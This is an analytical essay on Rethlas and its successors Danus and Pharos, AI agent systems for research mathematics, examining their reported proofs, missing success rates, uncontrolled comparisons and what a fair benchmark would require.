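The group has not published how many problems it gave Rethlas or how many Rethlas failed to solve. Liu calls the results list partial, and it contains only successes. Liu does report one failure, on a problem about matroids. Rethlas tried it three times, and its verification agent rejected every draft.

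Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate. The six answers from the 2014 list belong to five numbered problems, and the numbering goes up to at least 37. If the group tried only those five, Rethlas solved at least part of every problem it attempted. If the group tried the whole list, the share is at most 5 out of 37, or about 14%. The published results are consistent with either case. The number of runs per problem also matters, because solving a problem once in ten runs is a lower success rate than solving it in a single run.

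Other groups have published such figures. According to Liu, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved four open problems on its own in a study of 700 Erdős problems, or about 0.6%. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and released 372 families of results, about half of them unverified at the time. Aletheia also solved six of the ten problems in the first round of First Proof, which were lemmas that the contributing mathematicians had already proved. Because Aletheia's success rate was 0.6% on one set of problems and 60% on another, a success rate for Rethlas would mean little without a description of how its problems were chosen.

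The number of false acceptances is also missing. Experts check a proof after the verification agent accepts it, and a proof they reject would probably never reach the results list. A mathematician would want this number to judge how far to trust an accepted proof before checking it.

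## Rethlas compared with the model alone, and the limits of one loop

The models that Rethlas runs on can also solve research problems without it, so its results do not show how much the harness contributes. Liu uses three problems to compare Rethlas with models working without it.

| Problem | Without Rethlas | With Rethlas |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugacy of one-parameter subgroups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | GPT-5.5: correct proof apart from one citation, 44 min |
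| Zeros of matroid Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete after two prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample, 4 h 59 min |
| Manin constant conjecture | GPT-6 Astra: proof after many rounds of human guidance | GPT-6 Astra, with OSVerify: proof from the statement alone, time not reported |

Liu calls the middle column "model alone" and defines this as the model's web interface at its strongest setting. Such an interface can search the web and run code, so the table compares a general-purpose harness with one built for mathematics.

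### One-parameter subgroups

The problem that Brian Conrad suggested has three easier cases, in which the group or the field satisfies extra conditions. Ju and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 Pro and Rethlas running on GPT-5.4 both proved all three. In the general case, GPT-5.5 Pro's proof was completely wrong, while Rethlas produced a plausible solution with GPT-5.4 and one with GPT-5.5 that was correct except for the citation of a survey.

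The difference between the two Rethlas runs suggests that the model matters as well as the harness. But here GPT-5.5 with Rethlas did better than GPT-5.5 Pro did on the web, even though the Danus team considers GPT-5.5 Pro stronger at mathematics.

The agent's notes show some of the habits that its skills encourage. It first looked for a counterexample and then tried a simple group. One such group consists of the maps x ↦ ax + b with a ≠ 0. Its one-parameter subgroups send each nonzero t to

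x ↦ tᵐx + c(1 − tᵐ),

where m is an integer and c is an element of the field. All these maps fix the point c. Conjugating by a translation moves c to 0 and leaves x ↦ tᵐx, so the conjugacy class depends only on m. Enlarging the field cannot merge two classes with different values of m. Rethlas then gave up looking for a counterexample and drafted two plans for a proof.

It dropped one plan because of a possible gap. The plan divided out a subgroup, but a symmetry can act trivially on both the subgroup and the quotient without being trivial. For example, the map (a, b) ↦ (a + b, b) on pairs of integers fixes every pair (a, 0) and never changes the second entry, but it sends (0, 1) to (1, 1). The other plan avoided this step and became the proof.

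Liu writes that Rethlas received only the statement of each problem. For this problem, Ju and colleagues also told it to assume the result for perfect fields, one of the three easier cases. They gave GPT-5.5 Pro the same task, so the extra assumption did not favour Rethlas.

### Zeros of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials

A matroid is an abstract version of the pattern of linear dependence in a finite set of vectors. Every matroid has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, and according to a 2017 conjecture, all zeros of these polynomials are real and negative. On 13 July 2026, Ronnie Cheng and Liu gave Rethlas the definition and asked it to prove or disprove the statement. The appendix to their paper, *Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of matroids need not be unimodal*, describes the run.

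Four early approaches failed. One produced numbers that would have given a counterexample, but Rethlas showed that no matroid has those numbers. Rethlas therefore decided to start from matroids it could write down, and turned to removing vectors from a finite vector space.

The final example starts with the 127 nonzero vectors of a seven-dimensional space over the field with two elements. Rethlas removed the seven nonzero vectors of a three-dimensional subspace and six more outside it, which left 114. It proved that, when the removed set is small enough in a certain sense, the coefficient of tʲ is the number of j-dimensional subspaces whose nonzero vectors are all gone. Here there is one such subspace of dimension zero, 13 of dimension one, seven of dimension two and one of dimension three. The polynomial is therefore

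1 + 13t + 7t² + t³,

which has one real zero and two that are not real.

The loop contributed to this proof. The verification agent rejected an earlier version because it assumed, without saying so, that the remaining vectors span the whole space. Rethlas then stated the assumption and checked that it held for the example.

An older conjecture stated that the coefficients are always log-concave, meaning that the square of each coefficient is at least the product of its two neighbours. Rethlas's polynomial satisfies this condition, since 13² ≥ 1 × 7 and 7² ≥ 13 × 1, so it does not refute the older conjecture. Cheng and Liu saw that the method could. Starting from a 17-dimensional space, they removed the nonzero vectors of a six-dimensional subspace and 589 more vectors, and obtained

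1 + 652t + 651t² + 1395t³ + 651t⁴ + 63t⁵ + t⁶.

Log-concavity fails because 651² = 423,801 is less than 652 × 1395 = 909,540. The coefficients are not even unimodal (rising to a single peak and then falling), because they fall from 652 to 651 and then rise again. Liu's table lists unimodality as the problem Rethlas solved, but humans did this part.

Rethlas was not told to consider log-concavity, so it did not fail at its task. But a mathematician with a new method would probably have asked where else it applied. Liu similarly concludes that people still had to extract the general method from the agent's solution.

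### The Manin constant

A modular curve parametrizes elliptic curves with some extra structure. Every elliptic curve E over the rational numbers is the image of a modular curve. Both curves carry a natural differential, and the Manin constant c is the factor by which these differentials differ. Yuri Manin conjectured more than 50 years ago that c = ±1 whenever the map between the curves is optimal, a standard condition meaning that the map does not first pass through another elliptic curve.

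*On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) proves the conjecture. Suppose c is greater than 1. Dividing the map φ from the modular curve to E by c gives a map ψ with cψ = φ, at first defined only on the upper half of the complex plane. The coordinates of ψ have power series with integer coefficients, and a recent theorem on such series implies that ψ comes from a modular curve too. It follows that all c² points P on E with cP = 0 have rational coordinates. This is possible only if the rational numbers contain all c-th roots of unity, so c must be 2, which a separate argument rules out.

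Their appendix describes how AI systems found this proof three times, with different amounts of help. Ping Nie, who had not studied number theory before, began by prompting ChatGPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1. The models produced a claimed proof, but it showed only that c divides the degree of φ, which can be large. Zhuoni Chi then told the model to try another technique and later to consider global properties such as torsion and rational points. The later prompt was the turning point, and after several more, ChatGPT-6 Pro proved the full conjecture.

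Nie next started a fresh Codex session with GPT-6 Astra from the files in which only the weaker result was proved. He gave it no mathematical guidance, but told it that its earlier route was wrong and that a 22-page proof with a new idea existed. It found a cleaner argument, which became the basis of the paper. Finally, Liu gave Rethlas only the statement, using GPT-6 Astra as the generation agent and OSVerify on GPT-5.6 Sol as the verifier. Rethlas produced essentially the same proof as Nie's session.

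Liu's table compares the Rethlas run with the heavily guided attempt. Nie's session is a closer comparison because Rethlas also runs on Codex. The session shows that GPT-6 Astra could find the proof without Rethlas or mathematical guidance. Rethlas still found it with less information, since it had neither the record of failed attempts nor the hint that a proof existed. Measuring its advantage would require giving plain Codex only the statement, and Chi and colleagues report no such run. They also don't report a run of Rethlas with its own verification agent, so the contribution of OSVerify is unknown.

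The model's training may also matter here. The closest earlier use of the method is in a 2026 paper by Hongbo Yin. The paper does not appear in Rethlas's logs, and a second agent that monitored Rethlas's searches and downloads did not mention it, but GPT-6 Astra may have learned it in training. After Yiyang Wang asked Codex questions about Yin's paper, Codex needed only one more prompt to prove that c divides 2.

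The reviews of the draft are better evidence for a specialised harness. The twelve AI reviews that used Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 missed the draft's false claim that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers. OSVerify found the error while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, and suggested repairs for the three places affected. A second OSVerify review, with GPT-6 Astra, found nothing further. However, this is only one error in one draft, and an OSVerify review makes many more model calls than an ordinary one.

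### What a controlled test would need

Three problems are too few to measure the effect of the harness. If Rethlas and the web models were equally good and exactly one of them solved each problem, Rethlas would still win all three with probability 1/8. The people who built Rethlas also chose which problems to report and could have chosen differently if the results had been less favourable.

Computing time is another difference. Rethlas worked on the matroid problem for almost five hours, whereas the web model received two prompts, and nobody reported how long it worked or how many tokens it used. A web product may stop early because its developer has set it to answer within a reasonable time, even if the model could continue. Some of Rethlas's advantage may therefore come from working longer, which Codex could also do if a user told it to continue until it reached a goal.

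A controlled test would fix the problems in advance, use the same model throughout and give every version the same number of tokens. The useful versions to compare with the full system would be:

- Rethlas with web search but without Matlas
- Rethlas without the verification agent, so that the generation agent checks its own proof
- Rethlas without its skill files
- Codex without Rethlas, with instructions to keep working

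Experts would grade the proofs without knowing which version wrote them. If the full system solved 50% of the problems and plain Codex 20%, the standard error of the difference would be about 20 percentage points with ten problems and 10 points with forty. Forty problems would therefore be enough to detect this 30-point difference, but ten would not.

There seems to be no published test of this kind for Rethlas. Liu acknowledges that the evaluation of such agents is "still largely empirical" and lists rigorous benchmarking as an open problem. The equal-token test of OSVerify covers only verification. Nie and colleagues used no formal proof checker in the research runs that combined OSVerify with Rethlas, so the grading depended on experts and other models.

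An outside competition could test Rethlas on problems its builders didn't choose. Liu and colleagues report that another agent, ProofCouncil, solved six of the ten problems in the second round of one such competition, First Proof. No result for Rethlas in that round seems to be public.

### Three failures on tangent classes

The best-documented failure of Rethlas was on a problem about matroids. Over lunch in May 2026, Cheng told Liu about a new result that GPT-5.5 Pro could not prove, and agreed to delay posting the paper so that the group could test its own systems on the problem.

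When a matroid comes from vectors, it has an associated smooth space called a wonderful compactification. This space has a tangent bundle, which consists of the tangent directions at all its points. The task was to construct an algebraic counterpart of this bundle, called a tangent class, for every matroid, including those that do not come from vectors. The class had to agree with the tangent bundle whenever there is one, and numbers computed from the class had to satisfy two further conditions.

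GPT-5.5 Pro, Rethlas and Danus all received the same prompt. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress. Rethlas tried three times, and its verification agent rejected every draft, so Rethlas did not present a false proof as a solution. The drafts confused related objects, such as a matroid and its associated space, and mixed up the version of the problem with integer coefficients and the version that allows fractions.

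Danus solved the problem in about five days with some human help. Its first finished manuscript gave a class with fractions, although the prompt had asked for integers, a confusion Rethlas had also made. Danus constructed the integral class after people pointed out the error. The human authors also found a lemma in the manuscript without a valid proof, though the lemma is true.

Liu and colleagues call this the closest they came to a controlled comparison, because Danus used the same models as Rethlas for its workers and its verifier. They attribute the different outcomes to how Danus organizes the work. But Danus also used Claude Opus 4.8 for planning, consulted GPT-5.5 Pro 13 times, and had far more computing time. Its seven workers, active for about 50 hours, could have done 350 hours of work, as much as 70 Rethlas runs of five hours each. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success,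 three runs would all fail about 86% of the time, while at least one of 70 would succeed about 97% of the time. The real chance may have been close to zero, but three runs are too few to establish that.

### Why one loop falls short

Even so, a single loop will probably struggle with long proofs. Rethlas mostly follows one approach at a time, since even its parallel subagents contribute to a single blueprint. A partial result from one approach may be useful in another, but the blueprint is written as a single argument, which makes it a poor place to keep such results.

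The generation agent also rereads the whole draft in every round, including proofs of lemmas for which it needs only the statement. Suppose that each round adds one lemma of L words. After n rounds, the agent has read

L(1 + 2 + … + n) = Ln(n + 1)/2

words. With L = 500, this is 27,500 words for ten lemmas and about 2.5 million for a hundred. Ten times as many lemmas require about 92 times as much reading, and the irrelevant text can distract the model.

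### Danus and its fact graph

Danus replaces the blueprint with a fact graph. A fact is a statement with a proof that the verifier has accepted, and an arrow connects it to each fact that uses it. A main agent plans the search and assigns tasks to three to nine workers, each a Rethlas generation agent. A worker usually tries to prove one claim at a time. It searches the graph for facts it can use and opens their proofs only if it needs the technique.

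The main agent cannot add facts, so its ideas enter the graph only if a worker proves them and the verifier accepts the proof. If a fact turns out to be wrong, the system removes it and everything that depends on it. This happened in one of Liu and colleagues' six case studies, after experts noticed that a published source had defined "nilpotent" incorrectly. Danus withdrew 23 facts and rebuilt the proof from a correct source.

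The tangent-class graph grew to 3,157 facts, in chains up to 54 facts long. Liu and colleagues count 664 of these as supporting the theorem, while Liu gives 499 in later notes. By either count, most of the facts were by-products of the search.

Long chains make the verifier more important. If it wrongly accepted one fact in a thousand, independently, the chance of at least one flawed fact among 664 would be

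1 − 0.999⁶⁶⁴ ≈ 0.49.

Liu and colleagues report very few such errors, but they found them mainly through a final human review, which could have missed some.

Adding workers also does not help if none of them finds the right idea. In a problem about foliations, which divide a space into layers, Danus split the possibilities into five classes and solved three by a method the experts had not expected. It then got stuck on the other two, which the experts considered easier, until an expert suggested a suitable technique.

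Liu and colleagues posed all six case-study problems to GPT-5.5 Pro, which produced no meaningful result on any, but they report running Rethlas on only one, the tangent classes problem. Some of the other five may not have needed a team of agents. For example, five workers proved a conjecture on the growth of a sequence called the Matryoshka numbers in about 90 minutes, with no dead ends and no mathematical guidance, and a single Rethlas loop might have proved it too.

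### Pharos and stronger models

Pharos is a redesign of Danus for GPT-6 Astra and other strong models. It keeps Danus's fact graph, workers and verifier. The main change is a route board, a file in which the main agent records each approach, its current state and what to try next. Workers see only the part about their own route. They spend one to two hours on a substantial claim, compared with about ten minutes in Danus, and they can run large computations within set limits. Unlike Danus, Pharos does not consult an outside model.

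In its best-documented run, Pharos had to show by algebraic methods that certain spaces contain a rational curve (one that a single variable can parametrize) through every point of a given curve. A successful argument would give a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved by other means. Three mathematicians had tried GPT-6 Astra Pro on the web, with many rounds of guidance, without getting a solution. Pharos found a proof in 19 hours and 57 minutes without human intervention. In another run, with hints from experts at the start, it took 11 hours and 38 minutes.

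*Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle* (2026) shows how Pharos used results from one route on another in the first run. Pharos proved a fact on one route early on, and a few hours later used it to prove another fact on a second route. After much longer work on the first route, it combined a new fact with the one from the second route to prove the theorem. If the agent had followed only one route at a time, it would have had to abandon one and return to it later.

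The final proof uses only four of the run's 273 facts, so it would easily have fitted into a Rethlas blueprint. The full search was too long for one. Its median statement has about 660 words and its median proof about 2,200, which suggests a total of roughly 780,000 words. The graph was therefore mainly useful for organizing the search. Liu reports no Rethlas run on this problem, so it is unknown whether one loop could also have found the proof.

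### Whether harnesses still matter

Liu argues that stronger models make parts of a harness, such as detailed skill files, unnecessary. Instructions that once helped may even restrict them. For example, Danus's small tasks suited GPT-5.5, but Liu reports that they hold back stronger models, which is why Pharos gives its workers harder tasks. General-purpose agents are improving too. Codex can already work toward a goal for hours and run subagents, and Nie's session produced the Manin proof without Rethlas's instructions.

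Liu replies that other parts of a harness do not obviously depend on the strength of the model. A task longer than the context window needs a system to decide what the model sees at each step. A longer window would postpone this problem, but irrelevant material could still distract the model. Separate roles may also remain useful, because even a strong model can accept its own argument too readily.

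The evidence for this reply is mixed. The twelve failed reviews of the Manin draft were independent checks, so separating the reviewer from the author was not enough to find the error. OSVerify also divided the review into small tasks, which may be why it found the error. Limiting each agent's context may plausibly help in searches as large as the Pharos run, but nobody has published a test that changes only this feature. For a short proof like the Anderson counterexample, a current model in plain Codex might do as well as Rethlas.

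Liu recommends a larger harness only for some problems. For a problem that a user expects to be solvable, Liu suggests Codex or Claude Code, which typically take 30 minutes to three hours. Rethlas is for problems whose solution may have a simple logical structure, and Pharos is for those that need many lemmas. Pharos uses about a week's allowance of a Pro subscription every 12 hours, so trying the simpler tools first saves money.
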